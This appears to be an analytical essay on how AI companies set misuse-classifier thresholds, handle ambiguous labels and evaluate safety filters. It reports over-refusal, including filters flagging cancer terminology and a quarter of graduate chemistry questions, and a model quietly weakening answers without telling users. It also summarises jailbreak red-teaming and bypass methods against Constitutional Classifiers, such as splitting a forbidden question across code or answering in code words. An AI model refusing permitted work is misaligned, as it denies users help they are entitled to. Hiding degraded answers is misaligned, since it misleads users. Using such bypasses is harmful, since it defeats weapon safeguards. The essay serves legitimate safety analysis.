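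When the company can't check everything in the band, it should check the items where the best automatic decision has the highest expected loss. With R = 1 and H = 1,000, these are requests with about a 0.1% chance of misuse, where allowing and refusing each have an expected loss of about 1. At a 95% chance of misuse, refusing has an expected loss of only 0.05, so a check is hardly worth making. If reviewers have time only for checks that reduce the expected loss by at least 0.5, the band shrinks to between 0.05% and 50%, just as it would with a higher E.

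*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) proves that this holds generally. A designer can set a penalty for each check, limit the errors among automatic decisions, or fix the share of items that the system must decide by itself. All three lead to a rule that ranks items by the expected loss of the best automatic decision and sends those above a cut-off for checking. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) shows that when both types of error are equally bad, these are the items whose probability of misuse is closest to 50%.

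The most suspicious items are often a poor use of reviewers' time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues similarly that priority for checking AI answers should depend on both the risk of an error and whether a reviewer can do anything about it. In its test, when reviewers could check 20% of answers, ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value nearly tied on one measure. Ranking by review value did better on another measure, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors a reviewer can fix.

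The cut-off also has to change with the length of the review queue. Lykouris and Weng describe the usual practice on platforms as two fixed thresholds, where the system decides posts outside them automatically and sends those between them to human reviewers. This overloads reviewers on busy days and leaves them idle on quiet days while the system makes avoidable mistakes. Their algorithm sends a post to review only if the expected loss from deciding automatically exceeds the estimated loss from making the queue longer. In their simulations, it outperformed rules that ignore congestion.

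### When reviewers make mistakes

Doctors face this problem with imperfect tests. In the 1970s Pauker and Kassirer described a threshold probability of disease for deciding whether to treat a patient without further tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that they later showed an imperfect test splits this threshold in two. Below the lower threshold the doctor neither tests nor treats, above the upper one the doctor treats without testing, and between them the doctor tests and acts on the result.

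*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas for both edges. Suppose a reviewer recognises a share *t* of misuse and wrongly refuses a share *f* of harmless requests. In the notation used here, the expected loss from escalating is then E + *p*(1 − *t*)H + (1 − *p*)*f*R. Comparing this with the expected losses from allowing and refusing gives the following bands for R = 1, H = 1,000 and E = 0.2.

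| Reviewer | Escalate from | Escalate up to |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.02% | 80% |
| Recognises 99% of misuse, wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests | 0.03% | 6.4% |
| Recognises 90% of misuse, wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests | 0.03% | 0.7% |

The upper edge drops sharply because each misuser the reviewer wrongly clears counts as a loss of 1,000. A flagged conversation with a 0.9% chance of being misuse falls outside the last band. Refusing it has an expected loss of 0.99, while sending it to that reviewer has an expected loss of 1.19, so the company should refuse it without review. This is strange, since human review exists partly to protect people who are wrongly flagged. If H is large, review helps them only when reviewers miss very little misuse, and reviewers who rarely see a real case may miss many.

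A reviewer also can't supply a fact that nobody has. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built a content-moderation system that separates two reasons for doubt. If evidence is missing, such as when a video frame is unclear, the item goes to a senior reviewer, and if the written policy doesn't cover the case, the item prompts a policy change. Neither step would settle the login-page request.

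### While a case waits, and after a refusal

The calculation so far treats a check as instant. If the company instead answers the user while a reviewer looks at the case, and 30% of the harm happens before the reviewer finishes, the escalation band shrinks to 0.03–0.27%. For a conversation with a 0.9% chance of misuse, the average loss is 2.9 from answering and checking, against 0.99 from refusing at once.

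The company could hold the answer back until the check is complete, which delays any harm but also makes harmless users wait. If a harmless user's loss from the delay is 0.3, the company should escalate when the probability of misuse is between 0.05% and 71%. If the loss is 0.8 or more, which is plausible for someone expecting a reply within seconds, escalation is never worthwhile. Human review is therefore better suited to decisions about accounts than about single replies, though a stronger model that takes a second or two can still check a reply.

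Refusing also prevents less harm than the rule assumes, because a misuser can go to another service or reword the request. If 90% of the harm would happen anyway, a refusal prevents only 100 of the 1,000. The threshold then rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The flagged conversations, at 0.9%, fall below it, so the company should answer them, or escalate them if it can.

Harmless users can go elsewhere too, which lowers R. If a refusal harms them only a tenth as much, the threshold returns to 0.1%. The threshold therefore depends on whether harmless users or misusers can more easily replace the refused answer. A student with a homework question can use almost any chatbot, while someone seeking advanced help with a weapon may need one of the few strongest models. The low threshold still applies in that case, but not to information that any search engine would return.

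### Fallbacks and partial answers

Falling back to an older model harms legitimate users less than a refusal does, and helps misusers less than allowing the request. Suppose a harmless user loses 0.2 instead of 1, and a misuser gets 5% of the help that the stronger model would give. The expected loss is then (1 − *p*) × 0.2 + *p* × 50, which is lower than for allowing when *p* is above 0.02% and lower than for refusing when *p* is below 1.6%. For the flagged conversations at 0.9%, the average loss is 0.64 with a fallback and 0.99 with a refusal. A fallback works like a fast but imperfect check that needs no reviewers. However, the 5% is uncertain, and if the older model is nearly as useful to an attacker, the fallback gives little protection.

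The same model can give a partial answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trains its models to give what it calls *safe completions*. Earlier models learned either to comply or to refuse, depending on the request's apparent intent. The paper shows the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for identical technical details about igniting a fireworks composition. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, so a misuser could get the details by wording the request neutrally.

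Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. In the first stage, the model learns to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second stage, a grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and the reward is the product of the two scores, so a dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is. An answer can score well on helpfulness by pointing the user to safe alternatives. Given the neutral fireworks prompt, GPT-5, which was trained this way, withheld the electrical details and offered the relevant safety standards and a template without numbers. A model must still refuse when the user states an intention to cause harm.

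The company gives a pyrotechnician and a bomber the same answer, so it only has to decide how much detail is safe to give everyone who might ask. That depends on the subject of the question and is often easier to judge than which of them is asking.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in whether they were trained to give safe completions or to refuse. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, about as safe on the rest, and more helpful throughout. Human reviewers then compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version, and found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.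 On prompts about biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, against 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so this gap can't be attributed to the training method alone.

The evidence has two gaps. A licensed pyrotechnician who needed the numbers still didn't get them, so R has fallen but not to zero. Yuan and colleagues also scored answers one at a time, so their tests would miss a decomposition attack. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more cautious. It keeps the model's refusals and steers the model to add explanations and constructive alternatives, which lowers R a little and leaves H almost unchanged.

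### The dispute over very low thresholds

People who defend very low thresholds start from the size of the possible harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very likely, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy. Bursztein (2018), in *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, explains that Gmail's spam filter lets some spam through so that it rarely hides a real message. He argues that account recovery should instead turn away some rightful owners, because letting in a hacker is unacceptable. On this view, helping with a biological weapon is a similar error with far greater harm, so Anthropic's safety margin is a reasonable precaution.

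Critics reply that nobody knows H, which is the size of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that this particular answer causes it. Doctors have records of what happens to treated and untreated patients, yet *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to set the treatment threshold. There are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened. No experiment could distinguish a chance of one in ten million from one in a million, but the decision can depend on which is right. If the catastrophe is as bad as ten billion wrongful refusals, the first chance makes H 1,000, and the company should answer the login-page request. The second makes H 10,000, and the company should refuse.

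Companies that do estimate the cost of an error may measure the wrong thing. Bachar and colleagues based their estimate on the income a business loses when customers leave after undetected moderation errors, which leaves out the people the content harms. Their formula also counts every error twice, because it charges the company for each error it lets through and credits it for each error it catches. Elkan warns against measuring costs from two different starting points in this way. The formula used by Bachar and colleagues justifies a human review when the chance of an error is above 32%, but the threshold rises to 64% when the same figures are counted consistently.

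Defenders rightly reply to the charge of guesswork that a company can't avoid choosing H, because every threshold implies a ratio of H to R, whether or not the company states it. A company that refuses at a 0.1% chance of misuse is acting as if H were 999 times R, and one that refuses at 50% is acting as if they were equal.

Critics could propose limits on error rates instead of a numerical loss for each outcome. Franc and colleagues note that these losses are hard to set when they come in different units, and *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) replaces them with two limits on how much the system may leave undecided. But a system can meet a limit on one kind of error without being useful. Li describes a classifier that, in one training run, met its limit on wrong automatic decisions by making no automatic decisions. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage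 for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) studied a passport-photo checker with 14 criteria, where a strict guarantee covering all 14 at once meant retaking nearly every photo. A limit on answered misuse therefore needs a second limit, such as a minimum share of harmless users whom the company must serve. Together the two limits again imply a loss for each outcome, but outsiders can check the limits and can't check a private estimate of H.

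Another objection is that the rule adds up wrongful refusals as if they were spread evenly, but a virologist or a security tester may be wrongly refused every day. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz reported that ordinary cancer terminology triggered its filters, according to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*. Wrongly refusing such people may also do far more harm than average. If the harm of refusing a vaccine researcher is 50 instead of 1, the threshold for that person rises from 0.1% to 4.8%, and the company should answer a flagged request with a 0.9% probability of misuse.

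Defenders can fairly reply that skill also raises H in virology, because a trained biologist is better placed to use dangerous help, but this argument is weak for cancer vocabulary. In August 2026 Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but kept virology and toxicology off limits, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. The company rewrote the classifier's rules and updated its training data, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*. So a good part of the burden on biologists had come from a crude classifier. Anthropic could remove that part without changing its view of how bad a biological attack would be, though the remaining block on virology does depend on that view.

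Companies also decide whose losses to count. *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) describes a system that judges accounts automatically and reserves human review for a subset of managed accounts, where a mistake would do the most damage to a real business. This follows the rule, but it also means that only the customers who matter most to the company have a person look at their case.

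The most basic objection is that some things don't belong in the calculation. Escalation means someone may read a private conversation. At the lower edge of the band, 0.02%, reviewers would read about 5,000 conversations to find one case of misuse. Due process, the fair procedure a person is owed before a penalty, also requires evidence about that person, which a large H does not provide. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a hard case in which Anthropic closed several researchers' accounts without knowing whether they meant any harm. One had asked for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, which can be legitimate science. Anthropic acted because the researchers had also disguised their location and the purpose of their work.

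Defenders would say that this concealment was evidence about those particular people, and that a private company owes nobody help with virology. They can add that notice and appeals provide a fair procedure afterwards, but users can appeal only if they know that something has happened. Fable 5 at first weakened its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI without telling the user, and Anthropic made the intervention visible after protests.

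The objection also has more force against a ban or a police report than against a fallback, which hardly violates a right if the user is told. Setting a higher R for harsher penalties accounts for part of the difference, and is one reason for graded penalties like OpenAI's. But a large enough H outweighs any finite R, and the rule would then justify reporting people to the police on a 1% suspicion. A company that finds this unacceptable needs a minimum standard of evidence for bans and police reports that stays the same however high its estimate of H.

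## Cases with no settled label, and what the default does to the numbers

The decision rule uses the probability that a request is misuse. A company estimates this probability from examples that people have labelled, but for some requests, such as the one about the login page, nobody can give the correct label. The company can label these examples harmless, label them misuse or drop them. Its choice affects what the classifier learns, how well it scores in tests and which users it blocks.

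### Why a label can be missing

Reviewers sometimes know all the relevant facts and still disagree about the rule. One may accept a thriller scene in which a character builds a bomb while another rejects it, even though both believe the user is a novelist. Such splits occur even when nothing is at stake. In *Human-in-the-Loop*, Hechinger, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give an example in which 100 people judged whether a sentence about an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom implies that she is sewing. Thirty-five thought it did, 34 thought it ruled this out, and 31 thought it did neither. A simple vote would record the opinion of 35 people as the truth. Hechinger and colleagues argue that such disagreement isn't always error, and that some items have no single true label.

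In other cases the label depends on context that somebody could supply. A photograph of an injury may break a platform's rules if a user posts it to shock people, but not if it illustrates a medical lesson.

The hardest cases, like the login-page request, depend on a fact that only the user knows, usually their intent. A clearer policy would settle the argument about the thriller, and a caption might settle the photograph, but neither would show what the user plans to do with the login page. The user could explain, but an intruder would give the same explanation.

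*Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) introduced the term *label indeterminacy* for cases where at least some of the correct labels are unknowable, and every way of estimating them involves arbitrary choices or unverifiable assumptions. As a result, developers have no principled way to choose among the estimates. The paper's main example is a patient who dies after doctors withdraw life support, because nobody can find out whether that patient would have recovered. Intent is slightly different because the user knows it, but a blocked request leaves the same kind of question open, namely what the user would have done with the answer.

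### What happens when developers fill in the labels

Schoeffer and colleagues measured how much the choice of default matters, using the records of 2,676 patients treated after cardiac arrest at one US medical center. The outcome is known for the 1,026 patients whose doctors did not withdraw life support. The other 1,650 died after doctors withdrew it, so their outcome with continued life support is unknown.

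The researchers trained ten models to predict recovery and varied how they handled those 1,650 patients. They left the patients out of one model. For another, they assumed that every withdrawal had been right, so none of these patients would have recovered. For a third, they gave each patient the outcome of the most similar patient whose outcome was known. For several others, they used estimates from a panel of 38 specialists, three of whom had judged each of 1,428 cases. Depending on the model, they used the average estimate, the most optimistic one, or only the cases where the specialists agreed.

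The ten models performed almost equally well on patients with known outcomes, with AUROC scores between 0.921 and 0.927, but their predictions for the 1,650 other patients differed widely. Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as the threshold for continuing life support. Under the model trained on the most optimistic estimates, 0.6% of these patients would have fallen short of that threshold, compared with 52% under the model built on the assumption that the doctors had been right. For 323 patients, about one in five, at least one model put the chance of recovery at 1% or less while another put it above 10%. The models also ranked the patients differently, so rescaling the probabilities would not reconcile them.

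If a company tests misuse classifiers only on clear cases, two classifiers could get the same score but treat an unclear case, such as a request for a login page, in opposite ways.

Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, tried nine similar methods on fair-trial judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. A seven-judge Chamber first hears most of the court's cases, and a 17-judge Grand Chamber has the final word on a few. They took the Grand Chamber's decisions as the true labels, which made the 5,902 Chamber judgments indeterminate, since the Grand Chamber might have decided them differently. For one of these cases, where 1 means a violation, the prediction was 0.93 after training on labels that counted a single judge's vote as enough for a violation, and 0.02 after training on only the unanimous Chamber judgments.

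This evidence is weaker than the medical study's. The test included only 34 Grand Chamber cases, and none of the methods predicted them well. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect, the average scores ranged from −6 to 23. Weak models tend to give erratic predictions, which probably explains part of the gap between 0.93 and 0.02. The best method depended on the test. Leaving the Chamber's labels as they were, which is the usual practice, scored 14 on Chamber cases and −5 on Grand Chamber cases. Training only on Grand Chamber cases, weighted to correct for how unusual they are, scored 1 on Chamber cases and 23 on Grand Chamber cases.

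### One classifier, four sets of results

Suppose a million conversations contain 100 clear cases of misuse, 5,000 indeterminate cases and 994,900 clearly harmless ones. A classifier flags 90 of the clear misuse cases, 2,500 of the indeterminate ones and 995 of the harmless ones. That makes 3,585 flags, however the company labels the indeterminate cases.

| Indeterminate cases count as | Base rate | Precision | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
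|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.01% | 2.5% | 90% | 0.35% |
| Misuse | 0.51% | 72% | 51% | 0.10% |
| Nothing (left out) | 0.01% | 8.3% | 90% | 0.10% |
| Half misuse, half harmless | 0.26% | 37% | 52% | 0.23% |

The last row follows a scoring scheme in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), in which a model grades a user's intent as 0 if definitely benign, 1 if definitely malicious and 0.5 if unclear. In this example, scoring unclear cases as 0.5 amounts to assuming 2,500 extra cases of misuse on top of 100 clear ones, even though the score looks neutral.

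The true figures depend on how many of the 5,000 users meant harm. If 1% did, that adds 50 cases of misuse, and the classifier catches about 25 of them, because the wording doesn't distinguish them from the rest. Precision is then 3.2% and the true-positive rate 77%. If 10% did, the figures are 9.5% and 57%. The company can't observe this share, so it can either report that precision lies between 2.5% and 72% or publish the counts of clear misuse, clearly harmless use and cases nobody can settle. Out of every 100 flags, those are two or three, 28 and 70.

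The default can also decide which of two classifiers looks better. A second classifier might flag the same number of clear cases as the original but only 250 of the indeterminate ones. If the company counts indeterminate cases as harmless, the second looks better, with a precision of 6.7% against 2.5%. If it counts them as misuse, the original looks better, with a precision of 72% against 25% and a true-positive rate of 51% against 7%. If it leaves them out, the two have identical scores, although the original flags ten times as many indeterminate cases.

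### When the classifier gives no answer

A default is also needed when the label is known but the classifier returns no verdict. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models could screen protein sequences for toxins. The test had 844 sequences, of which 482 were safe stand-ins for dangerous toxins and 362 were benign. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a verdict on every sequence and cleared all 482 stand-ins. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 often declined to engage.

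Ali and colleagues' original scoring rule excluded these refusals, while their alternative counted each one as a judgment that the sequence was dangerous.

| | Refusals left out | Refusals count as hazard calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, true-positive rate | 2.4% | 83.2% |
| Sonnet 5, false-positive rate | 0% | 37.6% |
| Opus 4.8, true-positive rate | 28.1% | 83.0% |
| Opus 4.8, false-positive rate | 1.5% | 8.0% |

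Ali and colleagues describe the change in the true-positive rate as an order of magnitude, but it was about 35-fold for Sonnet and threefold for Opus. The false-positive rates rose too, which matters more on a service where nearly every sequence is benign. A third possibility is to let through every sequence that the model declined to judge, in which case a screening system would catch 0.4% of the toxin stand-ins with Sonnet and 6.6% with Opus.

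Leaving refusals out distorts the result because the models did not refuse at random. Opus declined 76% of the toxin stand-ins but only 6.6% of the benign sequences, so a refusal from Opus is evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of about 11.5. Sonnet's refusals were much less informative, with a ratio of 2.2. Ali and colleagues caution that a refusal reflects the model's policy and doesn't establish that the model assessed the sequence. All three models came from one company, so the results are weak evidence about other developers' models.

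### Waiting for context

A company can avoid choosing a default by withholding the label until somebody supplies the missing context. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models recognise when to withhold a label. The researchers wrote 2,166 cases, each an image with text, using the public content rules of platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. A case is *decidable* if the rules and the visible evidence lead to a single outcome, and *underdetermined* if missing context could change that outcome. The 1,248 underdetermined cases get a final label only after the researchers add an audience, such as children, and a purpose, such as medical or educational.

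Ten models, most of them since superseded, had to tell the two kinds of case apart. The best scored 64.5 out of 100 on a measure that weights both kinds equally, while human experts scored 88.9. Showing the models the relevant rules in structured form changed their scores by −3.8 to +5.5 points. When the researchers supplied the context, the best model got all versions of the same case right 35.4% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the experts.

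On cases that were underdetermined from the text alone, the image alone and both together, GPT-5.4 scored 10.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.4%, against 55.3% for the smaller InternVL3.5-8B. Lu and colleagues suspect that stronger models decide cases they should leave undecided. The evidence for this is thin, because GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 also scored only 16.2% and 8.2% on cases that were decidable from all three, where a model that always decided would do well. InternVL scored 1.7% on those cases, so it may simply have labeled most cases underdetermined.

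Supplying context works in the benchmark because the researchers decide each case's audience and purpose, so their statements about them are true. On a real service, the user would supply this information, and it may be false. A platform can often check whether an image appears in a news report, but a chatbot can rarely check that someone maintains the login page they want to test. Even this benchmark needed a default for disagreement about the rules, and Lu and colleagues removed any case that was still ambiguous after expert review.

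### Training, testing and live use

In training, the default label determines the probability that the classifier learns for ambiguous requests. If developers label every request like the login-page one as misuse, the classifier learns to score such requests near 100%, and if they label them all harmless, it learns to score them near zero. The evidence supports neither score, since the probability of misuse is still the base rate. A company that uses such a score in its decision rule is treating its own default as a probability. It may also count caution twice, by labelling ambiguous requests as misuse because missed misuse is harmful and then choosing a low threshold for the same reason.

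A classifier's test score depends on whether the developer's default for unsettled cases matches the test set's. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes classifiers with a third label, "controversial", for content whose safety reasonably depends on context or policy. A strict mode counts this label as unsafe, and a loose mode counts it as safe. Strict mode fits the Aegis test set better because Aegis has a stricter policy. Other test sets count borderline prompts as safe, on the assumption that the model will answer them safely. A developer who picked the better mode for each test set would get high scores, but those scores would partly measure how well the developer had guessed each set's policy.

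In live use, the default for uncertain cases affects whether a user gets a full answer. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a filter that checks an answer after each sentence and can label the text up to that point safe, uncertain or unsafe. Its strict setting stops the answer at "uncertain" or "unsafe", while its loose setting stops it only at "unsafe". The strict setting intervenes earlier but makes more false flags. Anthropic's blocking of ambiguous cybersecurity requests works on the same principle as the strict setting.

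A company can use one default for indeterminate cases when it tests a detector and another when it acts on the flags. In the worked example, it could leave indeterminate cases out of its tests, report a precision of 8.3%, and then block all 3,585 flagged conversations. Only 90 of them, or 2.5%, would be clear misuse.

### Why blocked cases stay unresolved

Banks learn whether a borrower will repay only if they grant the loan, and courts learn whether a defendant will return for trial only if they grant bail. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Similarly, a company that blocks a request never learns what the user would have done with the answer, and a ban also cuts off later activity that might have revealed the user's purpose. The company often learns little from allowing the request either, since it has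 no equivalent of a repayment record to show what the user did with the answer.

The default then affects the classifier's training data. Suppose the company in the worked example retrains its classifier with every blocked conversation labeled as misuse. The new misuse examples include 90 clear cases, 995 harmless ones and 2,500 ambiguous ones, so the classifier mostly learns what ambiguous requests look like. If it then flags 4,000 of the 5,000 ambiguous requests, the next training set will contain even more of them. Tests against the company's own past blocks would show the classifier improving. This default corresponds to assuming that every withdrawal of life support was right, which produced the most pessimistic model in the cardiac-arrest study.

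Training only on the cases that the company allowed creates a different error. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that repeated retraining on accepted cases alone can end arbitrarily far from the model that complete labels would produce. This can happen even if people don't change their behavior in response to the model. The proof doesn't show how often it happens.

Content platforms have a partial remedy for missing labels. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a system in which staff usually label the items that the system escalates, but many items that it passes automatically never get a label. The operators therefore check a sample of the passed items and weight each one by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. If they check one item in 100, each fault they find counts as 100. This works when faults are fairly common, but in the worked example only ten of the 996,415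 unflagged conversations are clear misuse. A 1% audit would mean reading almost 10,000 conversations for about a 10% chance of finding even one of the ten. The estimate of missed cases would usually be zero and occasionally 100.

An audit also can't settle the indeterminate cases, because the auditors read the same text. A bank could lend to a random sample of people it would normally reject and see who repays. To run the same test, an AI company would have to answer requests it considers dangerous, and it would still rarely find out what happened next.

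*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) proposes evaluating patients whose outcome is known separately from those whose outcome is not, using ordinary measures for the first group and expert guesses for the second. Companies could separate clear and indeterminate conversations in the same way. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest going further and predicting something that has a knowable label. Anthropic's sorting of cybersecurity requests by type of activity is a step in this direction, because reviewers can usually agree on whether a request involves developing an exploit, even when they can't tell why the user wants one. But precision would then measure the share of flags that involve exploits, and the company would still have to justify refusing the legitimate testers who were flagged.

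### A default applied to people: age prediction

OpenAI estimates whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the topics discussed, the times of day when the person is active and the age of the account. Under its original rule, in *Building towards age prediction*, the company would treat someone as under 18 if it was not confident about their age or had incomplete information, and would let adults prove otherwise. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* repeated the rule, and *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which accompanied the rollout in January, promised "a safer experience" in the same circumstances.

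The published rule is now less clear. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed people in a separate teen version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, says OpenAI may move an account there if a prediction suggests that its owner "may be under 18", even if the owner gave an adult's date of birth. The page doesn't mention low confidence or incomplete information, or give the probability at which an account is moved, so it's unclear whether "may be under 18" covers users whose age is uncertain.

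Adults can leave the teen version by sending a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company, after which OpenAI stops predicting their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have been placed in the teen version by mistake and see the check as an invasion of privacy. Mistaking minors for adults may be more serious. The Decoder reported that the system had done this about 12% of the time, which would be 12 million people with roughly 100 million underage users a week. A cautious default for uncertain accounts doesn't protect minors whom the system confidently classes as adults.

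False positives make up a much smaller share of flagged users here than in the detection of serious misuse, because minors are common. If 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are under 18, the base rate is about 8%. A system that recognised 88% of them and wrongly placed 1% of adults in the teen version would put 11 million adults there, but 89% of the people in it would be minors.

Unlike intent, age can also be verified with a document, so the default can be temporary. Adults who verify their age give OpenAI a reliable label, but those who would rather not send a selfie or an ID remain in the teen version. If OpenAI counted everyone who stayed there as a minor, its false-positive rate would look lower than it is.

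## Tests of misuse classifiers on harmless and harmful requests

Developers test a classifier on requests that people have already labelled, measuring how often it flags harmless requests and how often it misses harmful ones. Both error rates depend on which requests the developers choose, and the choice of harmless requests matters most when misuse is rare.

### How researchers build the test sets

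In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 filters from 17 developers. Their set of user requests contains 300 harmless prompts and 1,100 harmful ones, 100 in each of 11 categories such as cyberattacks and self-harm. For most categories they wrote 30 prompts themselves, took 40 from earlier datasets and had an uncensored language model write 30. Two of the three researchers approved every prompt, and the team left out borderline requests. Every prompt therefore has a settled label, but the scores don't cover requests like the login-page one.

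Test prompts written by a model can favour related models. In the first run, a small Mistral model used as a filter scored about 97% on a test whose generated prompts came from another Mistral model. Waibl and colleagues suspected that the filter was responding to the other model's style, so they had an unrelated model paraphrase those prompts. The Mistral filter's score fell to 94%, and no other filter's score changed much.

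Precision on a test set gives almost no information about precision in live use. On a test set where half the requests are harmful, 98.9% of the flags from the classifier in the running example would be correct, compared with 0.9% on the service itself.

A detector's measured precision also depends on which harmless cases the test includes. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, one detector's precision at a 2% attack rate was 7.6% when 27% of the harmless cases were hard to tell from attacks, 11.7% when all of them were ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them were difficult.

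Training a detector on difficult harmless examples doesn't always prevent false flags on harmless prompts from other sources. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors for prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts taken from public collections. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated false flags on look-alikes made in the same way, but most false flags on the public prompts remained. Shire and Kim trained three detectors, and none had a threshold that gave both an F1 score of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the public prompts. They chose these prompts to provoke mistakes, so the one-third figure isn't an estimate of the false-positive rate in live use.

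A threshold set on one collection of harmless requests can also flag far more of another. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors in *Beyond AUROC*. Jailbreaks are ways of wording or disguising a request to get past a model's safeguards. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions. One detector then flagged between 12% and 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on which language model it was protecting. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought this rate back down, but most attacks of some types then got through.

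### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes filters meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each rule, and the researchers made more examples by translating these, rewording them and disguising them as jailbreaks. They trained one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. The second scores an answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

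They then invited 405 people to attack an early version, and an estimated 183 took part actively. The attackers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field, and could earn up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten weapons-related questions. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had submitted a method that got all ten answered with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But this version also refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which made it too strict to use.

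A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, was much more permissive. In automated tests it cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it required 23.7% more computation. The strong result against human attackers came from the earlier version, not the one with this low refusal rate.

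The average also hides a large difference between users. The later version wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a graduate-level test. Like the virologist, a chemist might have a quarter of their conversations blocked with little effect on the overall refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while stopping the same share of attacks. This suggests that some errors come from the classifier's limited ability in chemistry, and that a company could reduce them without accepting more risk.

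### The 2026 successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported two ways around classifiers of the 2025 type. An attacker could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a file of computer code and ask the model to reassemble them. The attacker could also have the model answer in riddles or code words, which look harmless to a classifier that checks the answer without the question.

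They replaced the separate classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the question, but this cost 50% more to run. To cut the cost, they added a cheap first check that decides which exchanges go to the expensive one. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the protected model already produces while it writes. It is almost free and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second check.

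| System | Extra computing (2025-type system = 100) | Live queries refused | Serious bypasses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, 2025 type | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system's clearest gain is that it uses less compute. Cunningham and colleagues compare its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but the first is a share of queries and the second a share of conversations. In their own table, the 2025-type system refuses 0.073%, so the improvement in refusals is much smaller than that comparison suggests, and both intermediate systems refuse less than the final one.

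The evidence on bypasses is also weaker than it looks in the table. At the 2025-type system's rate, attackers would have found about four bypasses on average in 198,000 attempts. They would have had roughly a one in nine chance of finding one or none, so the difference could be luck. The questions and payments also changed between rounds of testing.

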